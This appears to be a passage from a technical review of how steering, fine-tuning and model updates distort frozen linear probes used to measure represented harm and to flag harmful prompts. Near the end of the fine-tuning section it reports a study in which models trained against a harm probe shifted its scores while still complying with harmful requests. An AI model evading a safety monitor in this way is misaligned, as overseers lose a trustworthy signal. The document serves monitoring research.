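An obvious remedy is to put the probe some layers after the point of steering, so that its score depends on what the network does with the vector. This helps, but less than one might hope. The residual stream is a running sum, so it carries αv forward unless later layers cancel it. For a later probe with weights w′, the change in score is

α(w′·v) + w′·(change in what the layers in between add)

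The first part is again arithmetic, so a researcher can calculate it and subtract it. It is present even if the intervening layers don't respond to the vector. The second part is the network's response, which can vary between prompts and so can change the probe's loading and noise as well as its level.

*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) examined steering vectors trained with reinforcement learning in a model specialised for mathematics. One layer after the steering, the shift was almost uniform, with cosine similarities of at least 0.8 (1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular), so a probe there is nearly as uninformative as one at the steered layer. The similarity then declined with depth, though it stayed above 0.3, and rose again in the later layers.

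Later layers of the network may undo the change. *Stories in Space* (2026) steered a model with the weights of a happiness probe at a single layer and found no change in behaviour. To find out why, the researchers read happiness probes at a series of layers. The score rose at the steered layer, but the effect disappeared within a few layers. When they steered a range of layers instead, the effect lasted to the output. A researcher who read only the probe at the steered layer would have concluded that the mediator rose but had no influence on behaviour, when the change had disappeared too early to have any.

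A rise that lasts may have little to do with the concept in v. *Steering Awareness* (2025), which studied whether models can detect steering, injected 18 concepts and followed the shifts through layers 28 to 41. The shifts all turned steadily towards one shared direction, by similar amounts for each concept. If a harm probe at one of these layers has some weight along that direction, steering towards any concept will raise its score, and the researcher will mistake a general reaction to steering for a representation of harm. Steering with unrelated vectors of the same length would reveal this.

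In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) made that comparison for behaviour. They steered a Llama model to translate from English to Spanish and a Qwen model to turn present-tense verbs into the past, using a vector built from the outputs of selected attention heads on prompts that demonstrate the task. As a benchmark, they replaced the last token's activation, at the steered layer and every later one, with the activation from a prompt with correct examples. Steering achieved 82% of the benchmark's effect in Llama and 54% in Qwen. In Llama, other vectors of the same length achieved at most 9%. In Qwen, three other vectors built from task data worked at least as well as the intended one, achieving 61% to 67%, and a random vector achieved 18%.

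The vectors were also 26 times as long in Llama, and 77 times as long in Qwen, as the typical difference between the network's activations with and without correct examples. When Shih and colleagues shrank them to the length of that difference, less than 2% of the benchmark effect remained. They also tried adding the vector at its usual layer and subtracting it soon afterwards. This removed the task-specific effect, so they found no evidence that the network had quickly turned the vector into a lasting state of its own.

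Lengths like these make a frozen probe's score hard to interpret. Suppose the natural difference between harmless and harmful prompts adds 4 points to the refusal probe's score, and a researcher steers in the same direction with a vector 26 times as long. The score rises by 104 points, which the researcher would convert to 26 units of represented harm. With b = 0.4, the mediated effect would be 10.4, which is impossible for a change in a probability. Researchers usually estimate loadings and slopes from natural activations, so the estimates may not apply so far outside that range.

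### Steering with the part the probe cannot read

A researcher can also split v into a part along the probe's weights and a part perpendicular to them:

v∥ = ((w·v) / (w·w)) w

v⊥ = v − v∥

Adding αv∥ raises every score at that layer by the full 2.4 points, while adding αv⊥ changes none of them because w·v⊥ = 0. If v⊥ alone still raises refusals by most of the original 0.30, the effect does not depend on the rise in the score, and the estimated mediated effect of 0.24 is no longer supported. If v∥ alone leaves refusals unchanged, raising the score was not enough to change the behaviour.

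However, steering with v⊥ cannot show that the mediator is uninvolved. The probe's weights w may not point in the same direction as d, so v⊥ can raise represented harm while the score stays the same. In the measurement model, a negative level shift then cancels the true change. The researcher would estimate a = 0 and attribute the whole effect to the direct path, which would be just as wrong as the original estimate.

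*Behavioral Couplings* (2026) used a version of this test. Steering a model towards one behaviour can also bring out another, perhaps because the two steering vectors overlap. The researchers therefore removed the first vector's projection onto the second at every layer. The remaining vector still produced the intended behaviour and could still bring out the other one. The vector added at a given layer does not change the score of a probe along the removed direction at that layer. An analysis using such a probe would therefore attribute none of the second behaviour to a change at that layer, even though the behaviour appeared.

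Shih and colleagues fine-tuned a model to track a hidden bit through a series of moves and fairly precisely located the state that stores it, in a 16-dimensional part of the activation. Changing the bit there made the model compute the next step from the new value in 80% of cases. Steering produced the intended next step in 64% of cases, but only 6% to 13% of the steering vector's squared length lay in those 16 dimensions. A probe confined to them would therefore have picked up little of the treatment. Shih and colleagues point out that later layers might convert the rest of the vector into the same state, so the small overlap does not prove that the effect of steering bypasses that state.

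### Frozen probes across released updates

Nobody chooses the vector in fine-tuning, but if training moves the average activation by Δh, it still moves the average score of a frozen probe by w·Δh. The size of this shift has to be measured, and *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) reports the most thorough measurements.

They consider a company that uses a probe to flag harmful prompts and then replaces the model the probe was trained on. For each of 16 updates to public models with up to 9 billion parameters, they trained a logistic probe on the old model, using 2,000 harmful and 2,000 benign prompts. They set a threshold at which the probe flagged 1% of benign prompts, then applied the probe and threshold unchanged to the new model. They tested two of the updates on a second set of prompts, for a total of 18 cases. To reduce the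 influence of chance, they trained five versions of each probe and made 1,000 draws of the benign prompts used to set the threshold.

In 10 of the 18 cases the share of benign prompts flagged at least doubled, in one it fell by more than half, and in the other seven it changed by less than a factor of two. These are some of the cases:

| Update | Benign prompts flagged, after ÷ before | Harmful prompts flagged | AUROC |
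|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to instruct | 17.4 | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to instruct | 6.8 | 41% → 68% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base | 3.2 | 42% → 57% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base to instruct | 1.6 | 37% → 43% | 0.909 → 0.913 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

(A base model has only learned to continue text, while an instruct model has had further training to follow instructions.)

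In the Mistral case at the top, the share of benign prompts flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The ratio of 17.4 is an average over the 1,000 draws, so it differs slightly from the ratio of these two figures.) AUROC fell by 0.0058 in that case, the largest change in either direction among all 18 cases. Shire and Kim also tried a small neural network in place of the linear probe in nine cases and found similar ratios, so the result is not specific to linear probes.

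A rough calculation shows how such a shift would change an estimated mediated effect. If benign and harmful scores follow normal curves of equal width, a rise from 1.01% to 15.12% means the scores rose by about 1.3 standard deviations. An AUROC of 0.917 puts the average harmful prompt about 2 standard deviations above the average benign one, a distance defined as one unit of represented harm in the refusal example. The shift is therefore about two thirds of a unit. With b = 0.4, a researcher would report a mediated effect of about 0.26 even if represented harm had not changed, compared with a total effect of 0.30 in the refusal example.

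Scores fell in only one case, the update from version 0.1 to version 0.2 of Mistral's instruct model. The share of benign prompts flagged fell to about an eighteenth of its old value, and the probe caught only half as many harmful prompts. By the same rough calculation, the score shifted by minus a third of a unit, so a true mediated effect of 0.20 would appear as about 0.07. The update also changed two settings that govern how the model handles positions in the text, and Shire and Kim do not separate the effect of those changes from that of the new weights. One case is too few to estimate how often scores fall, but it shows that updates do not always raise them.

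### Whether the networks really saw more harm

The whole shift in scores is measurement error only if the mediator did not change. The instruct models may actually represent ordinary prompts as more harmful, and the frozen probes may be measuring this correctly. Shire and Kim's data cannot rule this out, because both explanations predict the same scores.

Some of the cases make a real change in represented harm less likely. The largest rise occurred in Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1, which, according to *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), was never trained to refuse. It is hard to see why it would have come to represent benign prompts as so much more harmful. In the Llama case, the rate tripled even though neither model had been instruction-tuned. A level shift seems the more natural explanation for both. Safety training is harder to judge, because it might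 be expected to raise represented harm.

### Two moments account for most of the change

Shire and Kim also asked how simple a description of the change could be. Let m₀ and s₀ be the mean and standard deviation of the benign scores in the old network, and m₁ and s₁ those in the new one. Their two-moment model predicts that a benign prompt that scored P before the update will score

P̃ = m₁ + (P − m₀)(s₁/s₀)

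after it. The share of predicted scores at or above the old threshold is then the predicted false-positive rate. For example, if the old scores follow a normal curve with a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 1, a threshold of 0.33 flags 1% of them. Raising the mean to −1 raises this to about 9%. If the standard deviation also grows to 1.2, it becomes about 13%.

Before they had scores for the second half of their study, Shire and Kim recorded a prediction that the formula would usually come within a factor of 1.5 of the observed change in the flag rate. It did so in 90.5% of 63 combinations of update and layer. In many of these the rate had barely moved, which made it easy to predict, but the formula also succeeded in 17 of the 22 combinations where the rate had moved more. A version that allowed only the mean to change succeeded in 9 of those 22. In the first half of the study, the full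 formula succeeded in 86% of the combinations where the rate had moved, and the mean-only version in 27%. The formula uses the new scores of the same prompts whose flag rate it predicts, so it can only describe the change after the fact.

Subtracting a constant from the treated network's scores will therefore usually leave part of the error in the mediation analysis. Benign prompts differ little in represented harm, so the spread of their scores comes mostly from everything else in the prompt, the term w·r in the measurement model. A wider spread may reflect more noise, which weakens the estimate of b, rather than a higher loading, so s₁/s₀ is not a reliable estimate of the ratio of the new loading to the old one.

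### Why AUROC and CKA do not reveal the shift

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, as *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) notes. The two-moment formula preserves that order because s₁/s₀ is positive, so AUROC would not change if a single such formula described both harmful and benign prompts.

Shire and Kim applied Duan's proposed test for a stale probe, which is whether its AUROC has dropped by at least 0.05 or has fallen below 0.70. None of the 18 cases met either criterion. Across 156 combinations of update and layer in the first half of the study, the same criteria caught 1.9% of those in which the false-positive rate had doubled or halved. A check that estimates the new false-positive rate from the mean and standard deviation of scores on stored harmless prompts caught 91.8% of them and correctly passed 89.8% of the rest. A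 researcher estimating *a* would likewise learn more from the average score on harmless prompts in both networks than from AUROC.

Another common check compares the two networks' activations directly, with no probe involved. Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) is an index of how similarly two networks arrange the same set of prompts. Let X and Y hold the two networks' activations, with one row per prompt, and subtract each column's average from that column. Then

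CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. A value of 1 means that the arrangements are the same up to rotation and overall scale, and 0 means that they have no linear relation.

CKA does not detect a level shift because it subtracts the column averages. If fine-tuning added the same vector to the activations of every prompt, the subtraction would remove it and CKA would be exactly 1. Even when the change is less uniform, CKA depends mostly on the directions in which activations vary most, and a probe's weights may point in other directions. In the Llama update in the table, the lowest CKA at any layer was 0.993, yet the probe flagged more than three times as many benign prompts. In the Mistral update with the largest rise, the lowest CKA was 0.918. A high CKA is therefore compatible with an error in the mediated effect nearly as large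 as the total effect in the refusal example.

### Supervised, preference and reinforcement learning steps

Developers usually turn a base model into a chat model in stages. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains it on example answers. Preference training then uses pairs of better and worse answers, and a final stage uses reinforcement learning. Five of Shire and Kim's cases are single steps in such a sequence, for the open models OLMo-2 and Tulu 3:

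| Step | Benign prompts flagged, after ÷ before |
|---|---|
| OLMo-2, base to SFT | 5.9 |
| OLMo-2, SFT to preference training | 1.05 |
| OLMo-2, preference training to final model | 1.06 |
| Tulu 3, SFT to preference training | 0.78 |
| Tulu 3, preference training to final model | 0.91 |

Shire and Kim cannot separate the effect of SFT on the scores from the effect of prompt format, so their results don't establish that SFT moves the scores and the later stages don't. The base model received each prompt as plain text, while the SFT model received it inside a chat template, the standard formatting that marks who is speaking. They also repeated the analysis with probes that read only the last position of the formatted input, instead of the average over the user's message, and chose the layer again. The ratio for the SFT step then fell from 5.9 to 0.53, so even the direction of the shift depends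 on the choice of probe.

The later steps are more stable, with ratios of 0.75 to 1.15 at the last position. An anonymous submission that Shire and Kim cite, on two other open models, also reports that updates to a post-trained model move the threshold's flag rate less than updates to a base model do. The one exception was OLMo-2's preference training. With the probe at the last position, it more than tripled the share of XSTest's safe but alarming-sounding prompts that were flagged, while the rate for ordinary benign prompts rose by only 15%. A researcher who checks only ordinary benign prompts could miss such a shift.

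The choice of untreated network matters a great deal for mediation analysis. The largest of the later changes, the fall to 0.78, corresponds to an error of about 0.01 in the mediated effect by the same rough conversion as before, or about 0.03 when calculated from a threshold that flags 5% of benign prompts. Either error would be tolerable when the true effect is 0.20. A researcher studying preference training should therefore compare the trained model with the SFT model it started from, in the same chat format, rather than with the base model.

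### General and safety fine-tunes

Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B v0.1 themselves to compare kinds of training data under matched conditions. The training data were Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers, and two safety datasets, HH-harmless and PKU-SafeRLHF. They trained for 25, 100 and 400 steps with a low-rank adapter, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones.

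After training on Alpaca, the false-positive rate at the frozen threshold was typically off its 1% target by a factor of about 1.5, averaged over layers. After safety training, it was off by a factor of roughly 5 to 14. In all three datasets, the error was largest after only 25 steps, so even a short fine-tune can disturb a probe.

Shire and Kim disclose that some of the HH-harmless conversations contained prompts that they also used for evaluation, 55 of them after 25 steps and 763 after 400. The difference from Alpaca remained when they removed the affected items, but comparing Alpaca with PKU-SafeRLHF is safer because they found no such overlap there. The error with PKU-SafeRLHF was still more than five times as large as with Alpaca at every length of training. Each dataset had only one training run per length, so the results don't show how much the figures would vary between runs.

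The geometry resembles that of steering. After 25 steps on PKU-SafeRLHF, the average benign activation had moved by a vector of length 51, measured in standard deviations of the individual features, and the cosine between this movement and the probe's direction was 0.041. The movement was nearly perpendicular to the probe, but its component along the probe was still 51 × 0.041, or about 2.1. For Alpaca, the length was 29 and the cosine −0.001, which gives a component of about −0.04. A long movement can therefore shift the score even when it is nearly perpendicular to the probe.

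Shire and Kim interpret the safety result as benign prompts moving towards the probe's harmful side, but they don't claim to have shown the cause. This makes the refusal example difficult, because the treatment there is itself safety training. If the movement is a level shift, a false-positive rate 5 to 10 times its target corresponds to an error of about 0.14 to 0.21 in the mediated effect. If the treated network instead represents benign prompts as more harmful, some or all of that amount is a true effect of the treatment.

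A sham-trained control network can correct only for the shift that comes from fine-tuning in general, so any shift that comes from safety data in particular would remain. If the sham data resembled Alpaca, the control would show a shift of only about 0.03, and subtracting it would leave most of the possible error.

In these cases the probe's score moved as a side effect, but training can also target it directly. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* fine-tuned models to lower a frozen harm probe's score. The activations for harmful and benign answers both shifted across the probe's boundary, while the two classes stayed separable. The models still complied with harmful requests, so a mediation analysis using that probe would have shown a large fall in represented harm that the models' behaviour did little to support.

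## Changes in the direction that carries the mediator

A level shift changes every prompt's score by the same amount. Fine-tuning can also turn the direction along which a network represents harm, and then the scores change most on the prompts that the network represents as most harmful. The loading is λ = w·d, so if θ is the angle between the frozen probe's weights w and the harm direction d, then

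λ = |w| |d| cos θ

where the bars denote length. Representation drift, the movement of a network's activations for the same inputs as its weights change, can alter both the length of d and the angle.

### From an angle to a loss of accuracy

Studies of probes usually report AUROC rather than loadings, so it helps to know how an angle affects AUROC. Tsatsos derives this from a simple model. Suppose that the scores of harmless and harmful prompts follow normal curves with the same standard deviation σ, and that their averages are d′σ apart. (The symbol d′, for class separation, is standard and has nothing to do with the direction d.) If one draws a random prompt from each class, the harmful score minus the harmless one follows a normal curve with mean d′σ and standard deviation σ√2. AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive, so

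AUROC = Φ(d′/√2), and therefore d′ = √2 Φ⁻¹(AUROC)

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function.

Suppose the activations form two equal clouds, one per class, each with the same spread in every direction. The best probe points along the line between the clouds' centres. For a probe at an angle θ to that line, the distance between the centres is multiplied by cos θ but the spread stays the same, so the probe keeps a fraction cos θ of the class separation.

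A probe at θ = 30° from a network's own probe keeps 0.866 of the class separation. If the network's own probe has an AUROC of 0.92, the separation falls from 1.99 to 1.72 and the AUROC falls to 0.888. Most researchers would probably accept this loss of about 0.03 in AUROC.

### What a smaller loading does to the mediated effect

The same turn causes a larger error in an estimate of *a*. In the refusal example, it reduces the loading from 4 to 3.46. Fine-tuning raises represented harm on the harmful prompts from 1 to 1.5. With the intercept still at −2, their average score rises from 2 to 3.20, whereas it would have risen to 4 under the old loading. Dividing the rise of 1.20 by the old loading of 4 gives *a* = 0.30 rather than 0.50. Even with the correct *b* of 0.4, the estimated mediated effect is 0.12 instead of 0.20, and the estimated direct effect is 0.18 instead of 0.10.

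A 13% fall in the loading has taken 40% off the estimate. This is because the weaker loading applies to all the harm that the network represents, including the unit that was there before fine-tuning. If the length of d stays the same and the probe started out parallel to it, the estimate of *a* is μ₁ cos θ − μ₀:

| Turn | Loading kept | AUROC if M is unchanged | Estimate of *a* when the truth is 0 | Estimate of *a* when the truth is 0.5 |
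|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 100% | 0.920 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 17° | 96% | 0.910 | −0.04 | 0.43 |
| 30° | 87% | 0.888 | −0.13 | 0.30 |
| 35° | 82% | 0.875 | −0.18 | 0.23 |
| 45° | 71% | 0.840 | −0.29 | 0.06 |
| 60° | 50% | 0.759 | −0.50 | −0.25 |

When the treatment doesn't change the mediator, a turn in the direction that carries it makes represented harm appear to fall. The average score on harmless prompts is a useful check for a level shift, but it stays at −2 throughout the table because M is zero on those prompts.

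The estimate of *b* also changes, in a direction that depends on the noise. With a lower loading, the same differences in M produce smaller differences in the score, which makes the slope of refusal on the score steeper. The noise also becomes larger relative to those differences, which flattens the slope. For a small drop in loading, the slope in the treated network rises if M accounts for more than half of the variance in that network's scores and falls if it accounts for less.

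### Changes that a linear probe tolerates

Some changes in d do not affect a frozen probe. If fine-tuning adds to d a vector u perpendicular to w, then w·(d + u) = w·d, so the loading does not change. Suppose that d starts out parallel to w and that u is 0.58 times as long as d. The new direction is 30° from the old one, but it is also 15% longer, and the two changes cancel in the loading. A refit probe could use the added component to separate the classes better, but the frozen probe's scores would stay the same. Calculating a change in loading therefore requires both the angle and the change in length.

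Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, define the probe-invisible subspace as the set of directions to which none of a given set of probes responds. For a single probe on the 4,096-dimensional activations of Llama-3.1-8B, this subspace has 4,095 dimensions. In an experiment with synthetic data, they trained five probes and then gradually rotated another concept out of the space the probes spanned. When they transferred this concept to a second representation using only what the five probes responded to, accuracy fell smoothly as the angle increased and reached chance at 90°.

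Linear probes can absorb some changes in the activations if they are refitted. Suppose training changes every activation from h to h′ = Ah + c, where A is an invertible matrix. This covers rotation, stretching and a level shift. A probe with weights (A⁻¹)ᵀw and offset b₀ − w·A⁻¹c then gives each prompt exactly the score it had before. The information a linear probe can read therefore survives, but a frozen probe keeps its old weights and generally gives different scores.

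Such changes need not affect behaviour. Lee and Kondor prove that, under some technical conditions, if two networks give identical output scores for every input, an invertible map of this form connects their final-layer activations. The map can be far from the identity. In principle, a treatment could therefore have no effect on behaviour while a frozen probe showed a large change in the mediator, and the regressions would give mediated and direct effects that cancel. The proof covers only the final layer, and a fine-tuned copy has much less room to differ from its original than a separately trained network. How far real treatments turn these directions has to be measured.

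### Probes on distilled and instruction-tuned successors

Tsatsos measured how far the direction turns, using four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Each base model has two successors. DeepSeek made the distilled one by fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 samples curated with its reasoning model R1, and the original developer made the other by instruction tuning. In each of eight rounds, Tsatsos trained a probe on most of XSTest and tested it on kinds of prompt left out of its training data. The table gives the angle between the two networks' directions from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one.

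| Base model | Successor | Turn | Change in AUROC | Separation kept | cos θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Distilled | 34.9° | −0.003 | 98% | 0.82 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Distilled | 35.1° | −0.011 | 88% | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Distilled | 31.2° | +0.003 | 92% | 0.86 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Distilled | 30.5° | +0.010 | 95% | 0.86 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Instruction-tuned | 33.6° | −0.006 | 91% | 0.83 |
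| Llama-3.1-8B | Instruction-tuned | 24.2° | +0.017 | 90% | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Instruction-tuned | 17.4° | +0.027 | 88% | 0.95 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Instruction-tuned | 17.1° | +0.006 | 99% | 0.96 |

The directions turned by 17° to 35°, but the frozen probes' AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. On a separate set of prompts not used to train the probes, it changed by −0.015 to +0.053. The size of the turn did not predict the change in AUROC.

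This is partly because the classes had moved further apart. A refit probe on the successor beat the original probe on the base model in all eight cases, by 0.003 to 0.052. The frozen probe therefore captured only part of a larger separation. The "Separation kept" column gives the frozen probe's d′ on the successor as a share of the refit probe's.

In the distilled models, this share was 6 to 16 percentage points higher than cos θ. Real clouds are wider in some directions than in others, and a turn into a direction along which prompts already vary a lot adds little that even a refit probe could use. In the instruction-tuned models, the share was above cos θ in two cases and below it in two. Each share is uncertain by 8 to 19 points either way, and Tsatsos presents the comparison as exploratory.

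If these shares were the fractions of the old loading that remained, a true *a* of 0.5 would be estimated at about 0.3 to nearly 0.5, and a true mediated effect of 0.20 at 0.13 to 0.19. A monitor using such a probe would work about as well as before, but a mediation analysis could underestimate the effect by a third.

To test whether harm was a special case, Tsatsos built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety. Of these, 35 covered every way of dividing the eight prompt groups into two sets of four. The other three compared prompts by whether they began with "How", contained a capitalised word after the first, or were longer than the median. Distillation turned the harm direction slightly more than all 35 splits in three model families and slightly less in the fourth, by margins of about 0.01 in the cosine. It turned the prompt-length direction more than the harm direction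 in every family. Distillation thus seems to turn directions in general. If so, a frozen probe for an unrelated concept might be used to estimate roughly how much loading a harm probe has lost, provided the treatment does not act on harm in particular.

An earlier run included models trained from the same bases by reinforcement learning alone. On the same prompts, their activations had a cosine of at least 0.9998 with the base model's, and the frozen probes' AUROC changed by no more than 0.002. Tsatsos does not count this as evidence that probes keep working after reinforcement learning, because these networks had barely changed. A researcher studying these checkpoints could still ignore rotation, because the cosine between harm directions was at least 0.999, which would turn a true *a* of 0.5 into 0.4985.

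### Adapters and quantization

Duan found much larger losses. The benchmark covers two instruction-tuned models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, with probes for harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and what Duan calls refusal-compliance, which means telling XSTest's unsafe prompts from its safe ones. Duan changed the models in twelve ways. Some used quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits, and the others used low-rank adapters trained on general instructions, on refusals or on removing personal information, including one trained on top of a quantized model (QLoRA). With six layers and five versions of each probe, this came to 2,520 cells.

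AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in 43% of the cells with ordinary adapters and 54% of those with QLoRA, but in only 1% to 3% of the quantized cells. AUROC ended below 0.70 in 14% of the fine-tuned cells and in none of the quantized ones. Merging an adapter into the weights instead of running it alongside them made almost no difference, so the drop in AUROC comes from what the adapter learned.

The kind of probe mattered about as much:

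| Probe | Cells where AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | Median AUROC before | Median change | Approximate loss of separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 57% | 0.848 | −0.089 | 31% |
| Harmful requests | 36% | 0.946 | −0.024 | 12% |
| High-stakes situations | 21% | 0.983 | −0.014 | 12% |
| Refusal-compliance | 8% | 0.993 | −0.005 | 8% |

The last column applies the formula for d′ to Duan's medians. These estimates are rough, and they probably understate the loss from fine-tuning because the medians include the quantized cells. The personal-information probes were seven times as likely as the refusal probes to cross the fixed cut-off of 0.05, but they lost only about four times as much separation. The cut-off exaggerates the contrast because AUROC changes little near its maximum, even when the classes move noticeably closer together.

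If a lower loading caused the whole loss, an 8% loss would reduce a true *a* of 0.5 to 0.38 and a true mediated effect of 0.20 to 0.15. A 31% loss would reduce them to 0.03 and 0.01, and the researcher would conclude that almost none of the treatment's effect ran through the mediator.

Duan's results also suggest that a treatment can most degrade the probe for the concept it targets. Training on personal information degraded the personal-information probes most. Harm probes lost accuracy mainly after safety-style training and lost little after privacy training, when AUROC fell by 0.017. This pattern complicates mediation analysis because researchers usually choose a mediator they expect the treatment to affect. It also limits the use of an unrelated concept as a control. However, the refusal-compliance probes were an exception, staying fairly stable after safety training.

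In 42 cells, Duan also refitted the probes on the changed networks. The refitted probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC, so most of the information was still linearly decodable, and the frozen probes were using the wrong direction.

### Probes on a network that keeps training

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026), probes failed more completely. Those fitted at one point in a network's training fell to near-chance accuracy within 1,500 further steps in all three runs. A map from the new activations back to the old ones restored their accuracy, so the information had again survived. A pure rotation recovered only about half of the lost accuracy. Recovering the rest required stretching some directions relative to others, so the cosine of an angle would have been a poor guide to the change in loading. Dingeto trained networks with at most 160 million parameters, and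 larger models may drift more slowly.

A probe that performs at chance has a loading of about zero. In the refusal example, every prompt would then score around −2 in the treated network, and the researcher would estimate *a* as −1 regardless of how the treatment changed the mediator. With the correct *b*, the estimated mediated effect would be −0.40 and the estimated direct effect would be 0.70.

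Dingeto contrasts this drift with a case in which the information itself became harder to read. A 160-million-parameter model was first trained with auxiliary classifiers that kept 64 chosen words readable from its activations. Dingeto then removed the classifiers and continued training on ordinary text. The AUROC of newly fitted probes for those words fell from about 0.99 to about 0.80, close to the level of a control model, and most of the fall came within 250 steps. Rotation or stretching of the activations cannot alone explain the fall, because each probe was fitted to the activations it was tested on.

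Refitting the probe on the treated network helps to interpret a fall in the frozen probe's score. If the refit probe is still accurate, the direction has probably moved and the frozen probe understates the mediator. If both probes have become inaccurate, the mediator may have weakened, or the network may now represent it in a way that no linear probe can read.

### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement between Tsatsos and Duan comes from the construct, meaning what the probe is meant to measure. Tsatsos used XSTest, as did Duan's refusal-compliance probes, which were the most stable of Duan's four types. The two studies roughly agree on the prompts they share. Duan's comparison of the constructs under the same twelve changes tests this explanation directly, although the four datasets also differ in size and difficulty.

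Duan used the same approach to compare two kinds of treatment, quantization and fine-tuning. Work on the OLMo models suggests that the stage of training matters too. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compared the directions of probes for whether a model recognises that it is being tested. The base model's direction had a cosine of 0.72 with those of the later models (supervised fine-tuning onward) at 7 billion parameters, and 0.83 at 32 billion. The later models' directions had cosines of at least 0.998 with one another. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) likewise found that the largest change in probe accuracy in OLMo-2-7B, from 0.787 to 0.953, came with supervised fine-tuning.

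Using the table's arithmetic, a cosine of 0.72 would reduce a true *a* of 0.5 to 0.08, while a cosine of 0.998 would reduce it only to 0.497. This is another reason not to use the base model as the untreated network in a study of preference training.

The studies also differ in token position. Duan's probes use the last token of the formatted prompt, just before the network begins its answer. Tsatsos averaged the last eight tokens of the plain prompt, and Shire and Kim averaged all the tokens of the prompt or of the user's message. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared positions within the same networks. Its probes distinguish human-written from AI-written German texts in six base models and their post-trained versions. Within the text, replacing a network's own probe with one from the other version of the model lowered d′ by at most 0.15 on average. At the last position of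 the prompt, the same replacement lowered d′ by 0.7 to 1.9 on average in the upper third of the layers.

Many of the probes within the text were already at their maximum, where a loss is hard to detect. But even for the probes on short chat messages, which were below their maximum, the largest loss was only 0.16. If the separation starts at 2, a loss of 0.15 would turn a true *a* of 0.5 into 0.39, while a loss of 0.7 would make *a* look like zero. Researchers measuring represented harm should therefore prefer the tokens of the request. Zhao and colleagues' finding that harmfulness is clearest at the end of the request supports this choice.

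Small adapters alone do not explain Duan's losses. Shire and Kim's nine fine-tunes also used rank-16 adapters, and six used safety data. When Shire and Kim averaged over five versions of the probe, none of the nine runs met Duan's criteria for a stale probe, though one version in one run fell by 0.055. The choice of layer does not explain the gap either, since almost no layer in Shire and Kim's base-model updates met the criteria. However, Shire and Kim fine-tuned a base model, while Duan fine-tuned instruction-tuned ones, and they trained their probes on 3,200 prompts, compared with about 600 for Duan's.

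A change in input format can also make a probe fail, even if the weights stay the same. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) studied ways of adapting a model through its prompt. On a measure that combines precision and recall, a probe fitted under the original prompt scored between 0.77 and 0.83 with that prompt and between 0.16 and 0.73 after adaptation. Padding the prompt to the same length lowered the scores similarly. If a treated network receives a longer system prompt, a researcher who doesn't pad the untreated network's prompt to the same length may mistake an effect of prompt length for a change in the mediator.

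Training length and learning rate are harder to judge. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned them on text that used only some of its rules. The models soon stopped using the omitted rules, but their internal representations of those rules changed only after far more training. The time until behaviour changed was inversely proportional to the learning rate, and the time until the representations changed was inversely proportional to its square.

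Luo and colleagues measured how similar a network's activations were for a deleted rule and an equivalent kept rule. Their result concerns when a network loses a distinction. It seems to favour short fine-tuning at a low learning rate, but it does not test how long a frozen probe can still read the distinction. If fine-tuning rotated all the activations together, the similarity would stay high while the probe failed.

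The apparent size of the drift also depends on how it is measured. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) found that the cosine similarity between raw activations before and after fine-tuning stayed above 0.960. When the same activations were passed through a sparse autoencoder trained before fine-tuning, the similarity between their feature values fell as low as 0.557. If the autoencoder applies a threshold, a small change in the activation can switch a feature off. A researcher using that feature as a proxy could then report that the mediator had vanished when the activation had barely changed.

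None of these studies varied token position, starting model and type of adapter for the same probes, so it is not known how much each contributes to the gap between Duan's results and the others.

### Why an unchanged AUROC does not establish equal loadings

It is tempting to take Tsatsos's stable AUROCs as evidence that the loadings were stable too. But the class separation of a frozen probe's scores is

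d′ = λ(μ_harmful − μ_harmless) / σ

where the two averages are of represented harm and σ is the standard deviation of the scores within each class. Under the normal model, AUROC depends only on this ratio. It stays the same whenever changes in the loading, in the mediator and in the spread cancel out.

Suppose that fine-tuning does not change the mediator but reduces the loading from 4 to 3 and the spread from 2 to 1.5. Both networks have a separation of 2 and an AUROC of 0.921. But the average harmful prompt scores 1 after fine-tuning instead of 2, so the researcher estimates *a* as −0.25 and, using the correct *b*, finds a mediated effect of −0.10 when the true effect is zero. Changes in spread are common in practice, and Shire and Kim had to account for them in order to describe how benign scores moved.

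A real change in the mediator can also hide a drop in the loading. If represented harm on the harmful prompts rises from 1 to 1.5 while its direction turns by 48°, the loading falls by a third and the two changes cancel, so harmful prompts still score 2 on average. Harmless prompts still score −2, and with the same spread, AUROC is unchanged. The researcher would conclude that the treatment did not affect the mediator and would count all 0.30 as a direct effect, although 0.20 of it passes through represented harm.

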